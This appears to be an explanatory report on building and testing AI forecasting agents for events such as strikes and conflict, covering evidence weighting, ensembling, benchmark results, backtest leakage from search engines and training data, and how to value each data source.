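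The agent then has to check when each report was written, because a search engine may return an old article with today's date if the site has updated the page. BLF filters results by date and has a second model look for later information in the text. These steps keep later information out of tests on past questions, but a live system also needs to check for old news that appears recent.

The agent should judge each source's credibility by its past record on the subject, where there is one. When reports conflict, it should first check whether they describe different times. "Talks have failed" on Friday and "talks have resumed" on Saturday can both be true.

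A forecast should start from the base rate. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, prompts its own bots to give the outcome if nothing changes, then one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Giving BLF a base rate made almost no difference, because its searches found better data. A base rate would probably matter more in Marenga, since no search engine can find the team's own list of strikes.

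### A strike with contradictory reports

Suppose that on another Sunday the Marenga team asks an agent whether transport workers will strike in the coming week. One run produces this log:

| Evidence | Treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The team's strike list | 26 strikes in 260 weeks | 0.10 |
| Local paper, Thursday: bus drivers have voted to strike from Wednesday | Strikes followed 13 of 39 such reports | 0.33 |
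| News site, dated today: "Bus strike called off" | The text discusses last year's pay offer, so the agent discards it | 0.33 |
| Labour ministry, Saturday: talks "concluded successfully"; 150 posts link to the statement | One claim, from an interested party | 0.20 |
| Union website, Sunday noon: no agreement, and the strike will go ahead | A later claim, also from an interested party | 0.50 |

The ministry had announced a settlement after 10 of the 39 earlier votes, and strikes still followed two of those announcements, a rate of 20%. There are too few past cases of a union denying a settlement to calculate how much a denial changes the odds, so the model has to estimate it. If it estimates that a denial is four times as likely before a strike as before a quiet week, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 50%. If it estimates that a denial is only twice as likely, the probability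 is 33%. The log should state the factor used, because it is the least certain number in the calculation.

Other runs may find different evidence. Suppose five runs give 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.15, with the last two lower because they stopped at the ministry's statement. Their average is 0.37. In the study by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, and most of the benefit came from the first five.

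An average still gives weight to runs that missed something. Alur and colleagues added a supervisor, another model that reads the runs' reasoning, finds where they disagree and searches for an answer. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only if it has high confidence in the change. In Marenga, the supervisor would look for the union's reply to the ministry and might find that the bus company has published an emergency timetable for Wednesday. Suppose it then forecasts a probability of 0.55.

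The supervisor lowered the score slightly further, to 0.1125. A supervisor that could read the ten forecasts but not search did worse than the average (0.117) because it gave too much weight to outliers. Murphy tried a supervisor modelled on this system, but it did worse than a plain average, so the benefit may not carry over to other agents.

The last step is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5, so they multiplied the log odds of each forecast by √3. This improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108, a larger gain than the supervisor produced. The same formula turns the supervisor's 0.55 into 0.59. But, like the beta curve with equal parameters, it weakens warnings below 0.5, and it would lower the plain average of 0.37 to 0.28. Stretching that average away from the base rate of 0.10 instead would raise it to 0.67. With rare events,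 the team shouldn't use either formula until it has enough of the agent's past forecasts to see which way they err.

A survey of bot makers is little help in choosing among these steps. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* compared the scores of bots in its spring 2026 tournament with 33 of their features. Checking similar questions or markets correlated with better scores (0.34), as did scraping web pages (0.33). Stretching forecasts towards 0 or 1 correlated with worse scores (−0.30), and explicit base rates made no difference. With only about 42 bots, none of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

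### What each source adds

The clearest test of different sources comes from Alur and colleagues, who gave their agent web search, prediction-market prices, both or neither. These are Brier scores on 76 market questions:

| | No market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Adaptive search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, better than a model that had the price but couldn't search. Search improved the score almost as much with the price (by 0.028) as without it (by 0.031). Alur and colleagues conclude that prices already summarise the news and so greatly reduce the effect of search, but their figures don't support this well.

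On 1,610 harder questions from more heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the agent (0.111 against 0.126). A weighted average of the two, with a third of the weight on the agent, scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the agent's forecasts contained information that the price did not fully reflect.

Search matters most for recent events. In a live test on 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the agent scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

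Tests of trading agents give conflicting results on whether news helps. *StockBench* (2025) found that returns fell as its developers removed news and then company accounts, although one model, Kimi-K2, did about as well without news as long as it had the accounts. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested both removing the news and replacing it with news about a different company, and neither made the agents' decisions worse. Replacing the news is a more informative test than removing it, as with the substituted texts in neural networks. The lack of effect may reflect how quickly share prices adjust to headlines, so it doesn't imply that news is useless for forecasting strikes. None of these tests isolated social media posts, the source that contributed most to EMBERS' recall.

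### How accurate the agents are now

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, before the contest ended. A year earlier, one of Metaculus' own bots, a simple one rather than a specialised system, had come 37th of 551 entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

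*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. Adding weaker bots lowered the bot team's score, and the median forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

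Results on the ForecastBench benchmark are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts.

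Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out a weakness in the market half of this benchmark: forecasters receive the market price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, beat it once the analysis allowed for the 527 forecasters on the list. People and machines may therefore score similarly on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

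No prediction market covers bus strikes in Marenga, so the dataset questions are a better guide than the market questions. They include, for example, whether a figure from ACLED or an economic series will be higher on a later date. On 200 dataset questions, Murphy's BLF had a Brier score of about 0.14, roughly 20% lower than the 0.17 for simple base rates. On market questions, its improvement over the market price could have been due to chance.

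These results also don't cover conditional forecasts, which Alexander (2026) lists in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* among the problems researchers still have to test. An example is how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. A relief agency needs this kind of forecast when it asks how a ceasefire would change the risk of clashes in a district.

### Nowcasting economic indicators

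Language models' estimates of economic statistics can be compared directly with professional ones. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *LiveMacroEval*, a test in which four agents estimated 16 US indicators every hour until their official release. The agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, all with web search. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. Because the agents made every estimate before the figure existed, they could not have memorised or looked up the answer.

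The comparison forecasts came from Bloomberg's survey of economists, five regional Federal Reserve banks and ARIMA, a standard model that uses only an indicator's own past. To put all 16 indicators on one scale, the researchers converted each estimate into a predicted movement in share prices during the 35 minutes around the release. They used the past relation between surprises (the gaps between released figures and the Bloomberg consensus) and share prices. The score is:

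(*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *A*)

Here *A* is the agent's total squared error in predicting those movements, and *C* is the error from assuming that the Bloomberg consensus is exactly right. The score is positive if the agent did better than the consensus. If *C* is 100 and *A* is 117, the score is −0.08.

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004. The other agents did somewhat worse than the consensus, though all but the smaller Qwen3 model beat ARIMA. The agents did best on production and housing, perhaps because weekly data such as mortgage applications provide more recent information. They did worst on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall.

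A tie on this score is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it seems, because share prices also move for other reasons in those 35 minutes. That noise adds to both *A* and *C*, which pulls every score towards zero.

The researchers also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on a prediction market. Three of the four agents earned more on GDP than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every agent on consumer prices. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP for March, but they all depended on one released figure, so they provide much less evidence than 1,423 independent bets would.

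A later test, in July and August 2026, compared three designs that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One design was a team in which one agent delegated the research to another and a third checked it independently.

| Design | Score | Squared error relative to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −0.080 | 17% higher |
| Single agent with financial data tools | −0.055 | 12% higher |
| Team of agents | +0.020 | 4% lower |

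The single agent's forecasts were too far from the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.97 on a standard scale, while actual surprises averaged 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26, and it got the direction right 54% of the time. If every actual surprise were 0.62 in size, an agent that always predicted 0.97 would need to get the direction right 89% of the time to beat the consensus, while one that always predicted 0.26 would need only 60%. The team beat the consensus with 54%, presumably because it was right about some of the larger or more important surprises. Two months of releases are too few to be sure it would do so again.

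### Training models to search and forecast

Most agents are general-purpose models with a search program around them. In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained smaller models to do the searching and forecasting themselves. They collected 12,378 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold and had a larger model, Kimi K2.5, research them. The smaller models then learned to imitate its searches and reasoning.

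If the larger model can search freely, it often just looks up the outcome. The researchers therefore blocked pages published later than three days before each question was resolved. The larger model's accuracy fell from 84% to 74%, but it made twice as many searches and covered a longer stretch of the past. The smaller models learned more from these examples. The table shows Brier scores for a model with 32 billion parameters on questions resolved in May 2026:

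| Training examples | All 246 questions | 50 ACLED questions |
|---|---|---|
| General web research only | 0.437 | 0.347 |
| With forecasting research, no date limit | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| With forecasting research, date limit | 0.200 | 0.155 |

The improvement is large, but the starting point was very poor. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than the first two versions did. The best version still did worse than that on share prices and on one of the two sets of economic data. The best 8-billion-parameter model did worse than that overall. The ACLED result is promising, but without a comparison with base rates it doesn't show that the model could anticipate changes in violence.

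Cai and colleagues describe other projects that train models on questions whose outcomes aren't known yet. The model can't look up the answers, but the developers have to wait for the events to happen before it can learn from them.

### Repeated stories and long tables

An agent that reads ten versions of one story can become far too confident. Murphy tested a stricter way of adding up evidence, in which a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. The difference in log odds was:

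log((rating if yes + 0.5)/(rating if no + 0.5))

Ratings of 8 and 2 multiply the odds by 3.4, so ten results with these ratings that repeat the same story multiply them by about 200,000. The best version in Murphy's test therefore counted only 35% of each change in log odds, but it was still less accurate than BLF, which simply outputs a new probability after each step.

A uniform discount doesn't solve the problem of repeats either. Even with each copy weighted at 35%, the ten copies multiply the odds by about 72, which would raise the chance of a strike in Marenga from 10% to 89%. Counted once, the story raises it to 27%. It works better to merge the copies before the model reads them, as the team did with the 40 articles on the drivers' strike.

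An event file with 50,000 rows of 40 tokens each has two million tokens, twice what the largest model in Murphy's agent can take in. For long tables, the agent should write a database query and read the result, such as the number of clashes per month in one district. This is cheaper, and ordinary code does the counting instead of the model.

*From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026) found that forecasts of numerical series got worse when a language model summarised news without guidance on what to keep. When a model summarises news about strikes, its instructions should require it to keep dates, named sources and any denials.

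### Finding out why a probability moved

Agents give readable reasons for their forecasts, which makes them look easy to audit. In one of Murphy's examples, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the probability went from 0.50 to 0.05, rose to 0.65 after the agent found the president's order to rename the gulf, and stayed there for several steps. It fell to 0.28 at the final step, although the last search had found nothing decisive. The model had combined two earlier clues that the site used old static maps. The other four runs missed this, so the average was 0.57. The site didn't make the change in time.

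The log contains a good explanation for that fall, but a model's stated reason may not be the real one. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, yet they did no worse when given another company's news. GPT-5's estimate of inflation jumped from about 2.7% to 3% on 8 April 2026, and Zhao and colleagues linked the jump to a report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting. Both came out that day and pointed the same way, so the timing can't show how much each contributed.

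A direct test is to remove one piece of evidence and rerun the agent several times, since runs vary. In the WorldAtlas example, the standard deviation between runs was 0.20. With five runs with the evidence and five without it, the average would have to move by about 0.25 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Storing the retrieved pages and reusing them in every run would remove the variation caused by different searches.

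### Hybrids with statistical models

Whether an agent should make the forecast often depends on cost. Murphy's tests cost about $250 for 400 questions with five runs each, or 63 cents a question. One forecast a week in Marenga would cost very little at that rate, but an aid agency that covers 1,000 districts would pay about $625 a week, and over $160,000 to test the system on 260 past weeks.

*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) distinguishes between using a language model as the forecaster and using it as a reader that supplies facts to another model. As a reader, it could answer a few fixed questions about each article for use in a regression, as suggested for Marenga. It would read each article only once, regardless of the number of districts. At the prices Murphy lists for a small model, reading 10,000 articles of about 1,000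 tokens each would cost roughly $9.

In a third arrangement, a statistical model forecasts every district and an agent investigates only a few:

| Arrangement for 1,000 districts | Approximate weekly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forecasts every district | $625 | Hard to test on many past weeks |
| Language model reads, regression forecasts | $9 | Ignores facts that no fixed question covers |
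| The same, with an agent adjusting 20 forecasts | $22 | Misses districts that nothing has flagged |

The evidence doesn't favour using a language model to forecast when the data are mainly numerical. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which removing the language model from time-series forecasters left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. An agent is more useful when the important fact is unusual, such as a court order banning a strike, because nobody would have written a question about it in advance.

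For the third arrangement, the agency should choose the 20 districts by more than their statistical risk. A district with a low forecast and a sudden report of troop movements needs checking more than one that has had clashes every week for a year. The agent should start from the statistical forecast and explain any change it makes. The agency should store both forecasts so it can later check whether the changes helped. It should also have the agent investigate a few randomly chosen districts each week, because otherwise the agency won't learn what the flags miss.

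## Testing without hindsight and measuring what each source adds

An aid agency that lets an agent adjust its forecasts may have to wait a year or more to learn whether the adjustments help. Testing on past events gives an answer in days, but the answer is reliable only if the system has no information from after each forecast date. If that information includes the outcome, the test will overstate how well the system forecasts.

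### Replaying the past one week at a time

A replay test moves through the record in order and shows the system only what had arrived by each date. With Marenga's 260 weeks, the team could run it as follows:

1. Set the date to the Sunday that ends week 104.
2. Rebuild the inputs from that day's vintage, using only what the team's software had collected by then.
3. Train the model on the weeks so far, with the outcomes as the team knew them on that day.
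4. Store a probability for week 105.
5. Move forward one Sunday and repeat, ending with the forecast for week 260.
6. Score the 156 forecasts against the settled list of strikes.

Each test forecast must also use the keywords, source weights, actor lists, date rules and anything else people adjusted over the years as they stood on the forecast date. For example, it can't use a keyword that someone added after the dispute it is trying to forecast. The base rate of 0.10 comes from all 260 weeks, so on the first Sunday the simple forecast should use only the strikes in the first 104.

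The team should choose the model's settings on an early stretch of weeks and keep the last stretch for one final test. If it tries 40 versions on the same weeks and reports the best, part of that version's score will be luck.

### Six routes of leakage

| Route | How later information gets in | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Revised figures | The archive holds corrected values | Run the test on first releases and on final figures, and compare |
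| Edited pages | A page keeps its old date after an update | Compare a sample with copies saved at the time |
| Search engines | Date filters fail, and today's ranking favours what later became important | Look for later events in the retrieved pages |
| Choice of questions | A developer picks questions knowing which ones have an answer | Ask whether anyone could confirm every possible answer by now |
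| Language models | The training text covers the outcome | Compare with a model whose training ended earlier |
| Random splits | Copies of one story land in both training and test data | Repeat the test with a split by date |

Most of an AI system's apparent lead over the US ensemble in forecasting COVID-19 hospitalisations came from revised figures. Company accounts carry the same risk. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original values. A sensible precaution is to give a model only information available on the date the forecast is issued, as Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) did for river forecasting in *RiverFormer*. They treated one rival model as a secondary comparison because its inputs included river flows reconstructed later.

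### Web pages and search engines

Many tests of forecasting agents rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 settled questions from Metaculus. With the filter set to each question's opening date, Google returned at least one page with a major clue from after that date for 71% of questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

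One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but updated with new launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article beside a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages showed wrong dates. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows that there was none by 2024.

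The researchers then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, no better than without search, and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. That gap is larger than it would be in a normal test, because the model saw the leaking pages without the many clean ones around them, and the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

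Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a more realistic comparison in *ForecastGym*. Every two days, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions with date filters on and had the same model forecast from the results.

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
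|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from facts that were already public and from mistakes by the model that judged the pages. The filters also discard good evidence. Only 37% of the recorded documents had a date, so a strict rule requiring one would have dropped the rest.

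Screening the pages with a second model reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still leaked after filtering. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Murphy found at least one suspect result for 14 of 76 questions that used web search.

Screening pages can't correct the search engine's ranking of them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page were genuine and correctly dated, the selection would still hint at later events. The only complete remedy is to save the search results on the day, as Tao and colleagues did. A team without saved results can use a fixed archive and a simple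 word-matching search, which isn't influenced by later events but will probably find less.

### Questions that give away their answers

If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the forecaster can work out the answer from the date of the test. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues.

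Writing questions from old news reports causes a related problem, because reporters rarely cover what didn't happen. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have asked beforehand. The Marenga team avoids both problems by forecasting every week, but it would face them again if it built its test from weeks in which newspapers had reported a dispute.

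### Models trained after the event

A language model may have memorised an outcome in training even when its search results don't reveal it. Developers often check for this by comparing scores on questions from before and after the model's training ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after training ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still scored significantly higher on the older questions. Training data is more useful for predicting events soon after training than events months later, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

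They describe partial memory with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The squared error is then multiplied by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the honest forecast in Marenga is always 0.10 and *w* is 0.5. Before a strike, the forecast rises to 0.55 and its squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.20. Before a quiet week, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. The error falls by 75% in both cases, but if strikes occur in 10% of weeks, they account for nine tenths of the false improvement. Even a slight memory of the outcome therefore distorts tests on surprising events the most. Obscure events are safer to test on, because the training text may not mention them.

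An older model can help to measure leakage. Suppose a model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 on questions from before the end of its training to 0.18 on later ones. On the same questions, the score of a model whose training ended before any of them worsens from 0.17 to 0.19. If both models lose accuracy with time in the same way, time accounts for 0.02 of the first model's change of 0.06 and leakage for the other 0.04, so its corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.16. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may fail if the older model is weak. It may then have little accuracy to lose, and the comparison would overstate the leakage.

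Published training cutoffs are also only approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its knowledge ran to November, and it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. The answer may have been a guess, since people were already discussing the meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its weights can't contain anything later.

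Another check is to give the model a date and no evidence, then ask what happened. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether US growth had been above 2% in a given quarter. Models that couldn't have known the answers scored as high as 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, apparently because they had learned which eras tend to have strong growth. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model remembers the outcomes. But six of seven modern models beat a series of models trained only on earlier text, so they probably remembered something. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study in which this instruction left a 52% gap between the model and one that actually lacked the knowledge.

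### One story on both sides of the split

Developers of ordinary classifiers often assign items to training and test data at random. This is a mistake with news because copies of the same story can end up in both sets. If 20% of articles go into the test data, a story with five copies has a 67% chance of appearing in both, and the story about the Marenga drivers' strike, with 40 reprints, is almost certain to.

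*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 49,799 financial articles. The models predicted whether a share price would rise or fall after an article came out. The score is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Model | Random split | Split by date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on vectors from FinBERT, a financial language model | 0.068 | 0.060 | 1.1 |
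| Random forest on word weights and numerical data | 0.157 | 0.032 | 4.9 |
| Boosted trees on the same inputs | 0.076 | 0.012 | 6.5 |

The random split raised scores most for flexible models with many inputs, so the highest scores were often the least reliable. The ratio of the random-split score to the date-split score can mislead when the date-split score is near zero. The boosted trees have the highest ratio, but the random forest's score fell twice as far. In another set of articles, the ratio reached 28.9 only because the date-split score was 0.001.

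Another cause, besides duplicates, is that articles from the same weeks share a market mood and have overlapping price windows. Splitting the data by date removes most of this problem, but items on either side of the boundary can still overlap. The Marenga team should put all items about a dispute on the same side of the split and leave a gap between the training and test weeks that is longer than most strikes.

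### Four ways to value a source

Once the test is clean, the team can ask what each source contributes. Suppose it replays every combination of news, posts and diesel prices and gets these Brier scores:

| Sources | Score | Sources | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 0.090 | News and posts | 0.076 |
| News | 0.078 | News and diesel | 0.076 |
| Posts | 0.080 | Posts and diesel | 0.074 |
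| Diesel | 0.089 | All three | 0.070 |

Removing a source from the full system is called ablation. Without news the score rises from 0.070 to 0.074, so by this measure news is worth 0.004. Used alone, news improves on the base rate by 0.012. The two figures differ because posts repeat much of the news. A third method averages a source's contribution over every order in which the team could have added the sources. This average is called the Shapley value, and for three sources it is:

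value = (gain when first)/3 + (sum of the two gains when second)/6 + (gain when last)/3

For news this gives 0.012/3 + (0.004 + 0.013)/6 + 0.004/3, or about 0.008.

| Source | Removed from the full system | Used alone | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Posts | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Diesel | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Diesel looks useless alone but valuable in the full system because it mainly helps show when a burst of posts is serious. The averages add up to the whole gain of 0.020, unlike the other two columns, but they are the wrong numbers to use for most decisions. A team that wants to cancel a subscription needs the first column, and one that can afford only a single source needs the second. Calculating the averages also requires a model for every combination of sources, or 1,024 models for ten sources, although a random sample of the orders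 in which sources can be added gives a good estimate.

The fourth method replaces a source's content with shuffled content, which removes the information but keeps the model the same size. On the Time-MMD benchmark, this method showed which networks made no use of their text. The team could give each week the posts from another week and retrain the model. If it shuffles the posts only after training, the model will still rely on them, and the loss of accuracy will exaggerate how much the real posts contributed. Removing a source also calls for retraining, so that the model can learn to compensate with the remaining sources.

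Swapping one supplier for another is also a useful test. Tao and colleagues gave one model the recorded results of each search service in turn, and its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. That spread of 0.043 was larger than the spread of 0.027 between four models using the same service. Most of the difference between services came from one poor service, as the other three were within 0.006 of each other. Even so, a team that spends weeks comparing models but accepts the default search engine probably has its priorities wrong.

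### What happened when EMBERS lost half its sources

Muthiah and colleagues compared the full EMBERS system with versions that used only one kind of source. The figures are changes relative to the full system.

| Sources kept | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| News, blogs and other non-social sources | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

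Alerts based on social media caught more of the protests, but those based on news came earlier. The developers say this is because organisers often announce protests in traditional media, while social media carry daily chatter. That is probably part of the reason, though their earlier paper also attributed long lead times to Facebook event pages. Lead time is averaged over the alerts that matched a protest, so it also changes when a system matches different protests.

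Precision rose in both cases, which seems to imply that each kind of source spoils the other. The developers don't explain it, but their figures suggest an answer. Suppose there were 100 protests, and the full system had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.50. The percentages then imply:

| Sources | Alerts | Protests matched | Unmatched alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Social media | 102 | 69 | 33 |
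| News, blogs and other non-social sources | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The two partial systems issue 162 alerts between them, almost exactly as many as the full system. Their matches add up to 123, but the full system matches only 80 protests, so both partial systems must have matched about 43 of the same protests. Under the scoring rules, each protest can match only one alert, so a second alert for the same protest counts as a false alarm. These second alerts account for nearly all of the full system's extra errors.

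The two lists would be 64% and 37% as long as the full one whatever starting values were assumed. The explanation is still an inference. It treats the percentages as relative changes, which caps the full system's precision at 0.56, since 1.79 times that precision can't exceed 1. EMBERS had a reported precision of 0.59 or more at its yearly reviews, so the ablation apparently used another period or weaker filtering. Alerts in a shorter list also have less competition for matches under the lenient seven-day rule. A fairer test would have made each version issue the same number of alerts.

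If the inference is right, precision fell mainly because of poor merging. The engine's rule on duplicates let through two alerts for one protest if they named different causes. Better merging could have kept the recall of both kinds of source without that loss of precision.

### Surprising events and the base rate

EMBERS beat a model based on recent protest rates mainly in months of major unrest. To test this more formally, Muthiah and colleagues defined which protest counts were surprising. They counted the previous three months of protests by country, group and cause. From the totals for each pair of these features, they calculated how many protests to expect for each combination of all three, and scaled the results to the current month's total. They classed a combination as surprising if its actual count differed from the expected one by more than five standard deviations.

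They list 13 such cases from May 2013 to October 2014, including the Brazilian protests of June 2013 and the Venezuelan student protests of early 2014. They chart the two systems' recall on surprising events and conclude that EMBERS forecast these surges consistently.

The comparison favours EMBERS in two ways. The simple model forecasts from the last three months, but the definition selects events that those months don't explain, so the model was bound to do badly. A system that predicted a surge every month would also have perfect recall, because recall ignores false alarms, including errors like EMBERS's overestimate of a wave of truckers' protests in Colombia in February 2015.

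The list also counts Brazil in both June and July 2013. By July the protests had filled the news for weeks, so forecasting more of them took much less skill than forecasting the first. EMBERS missed the start of that wave but predicted its peak. Scoring the first week of each surge separately, and including quiet weeks with similar warning signs, would be more informative.

### A conflict model with one source

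The strongest challenge to systems that combine many sources comes from conflict forecasting. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network, HydraNet, only on past deaths in UCDP's data. It treats each month as a picture, with a pixel for each grid cell about 55 km wide and brightness showing the number of deaths. The network learns how the pictures change from month to month and predicts the next 36. He tuned it on data from 2013–2015 and tested it on 2016–2018.

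He compared it with the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used protests, geography, economic data and political institutions. Average precision is higher when a model ranks the violent cells first, and a random ranking would score about 0.005.

| Type of violence | Average precision: VIEWS / HydraNet | Brier score: VIEWS / HydraNet |
|---|---|---|
| Involving a state | 0.272 / 0.304 | 0.005 / 0.009 |
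| Between non-state groups | 0.047 / 0.134 | 0.002 / 0.004 |
| Against civilians | 0.138 / 0.162 | 0.003 / 0.007 |

HydraNet ranked the cells better but gave worse probabilities. If about 0.5% of cells see violence involving a state, a forecast of zero everywhere would score about 0.005, much better than HydraNet's 0.009 (lower is better). This may be because HydraNet's training deliberately emphasised violent places and rare events, which tends to push probabilities too high. Recalibration might fix that. As published, the model could help an agency choose which districts to watch, but not how much to spend on each.

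The two systems differ in both their inputs and their method, so the result doesn't show that the other sources are worthless. VIEWS gave tree-based models hand-made summaries of past violence, while HydraNet learned its own summaries. The decisive test would be to add protests or food prices to HydraNet as extra channels and change nothing else. Until someone runs it, a network like HydraNet is a better baseline than the simple rate of past events. If a system with many sources can't beat that baseline, its results don't show that the extra sources are worth adding.

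### How many weeks a test needs

Suppose Marenga's replay shows that adding posts improves the Brier score by 0.010. The improvement isn't the same every week. Say the posts reduce the squared error by 0.19 in strike weeks and increase it by 0.01 in quiet ones. With strikes in a tenth of weeks, the average gain is 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.010, and the standard deviation of the weekly gains is 0.06. After a year:

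standard error = 0.06/√52 = 0.0083

95% interval = 0.010 ± 1.96 × 0.0083 = −0.006 to 0.026

The interval includes zero, so the test is inconclusive. The posts could be harmful or more than twice as good as they look. For the interval to exclude zero, the team needs about:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.06/0.010)² = 138 weeks

Even 138 weeks of data would give a clear result only about half the time, because the observed gain will often be smaller than the true one. An 80% chance of a clear result would require about 283 weeks, which is longer than Marenga's whole record.

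The main difficulty is that strikes are rare. A typical year has five, and about one year in ten has two or fewer. In such a year, the same useful posts would appear to make the forecasts worse.

The formula also assumes that the weeks are independent, but long disputes make neighbouring weeks alike. If the correlation between one week's gain and the next is 0.2 and fades steadily after that, the test needs 207 weeks instead of 138. Adding more cities helps, but they aren't fully independent either, because a national strike affects them all at once. A block bootstrap allows for this dependence by drawing whole weeks or months at random, with all their cities, and recalculating the gain each time.

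Economic forecasters have the same problem. Arunkumar and colleagues also had models read central-bank documents to help estimate US growth over 50 quarters, and checked whether models that might remember the outcomes gave better estimates than the memory-free ones. The errors differed by a few per cent, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, so it couldn't show whether memory had helped.

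A statistically significant result can also weaken or disappear when the data change. Xue and colleagues found that news of mergers and acquisitions predicted share prices with a score of 0.138. When they shuffled the outcomes 10,000 times, the scores averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.036, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But adding two months of training data halved the score to 0.068, and the pattern was absent from American news of 2009–2020. In an earlier trial of 12 kinds of news, mergers had a *p*-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.42 after correction for the 12 tests.

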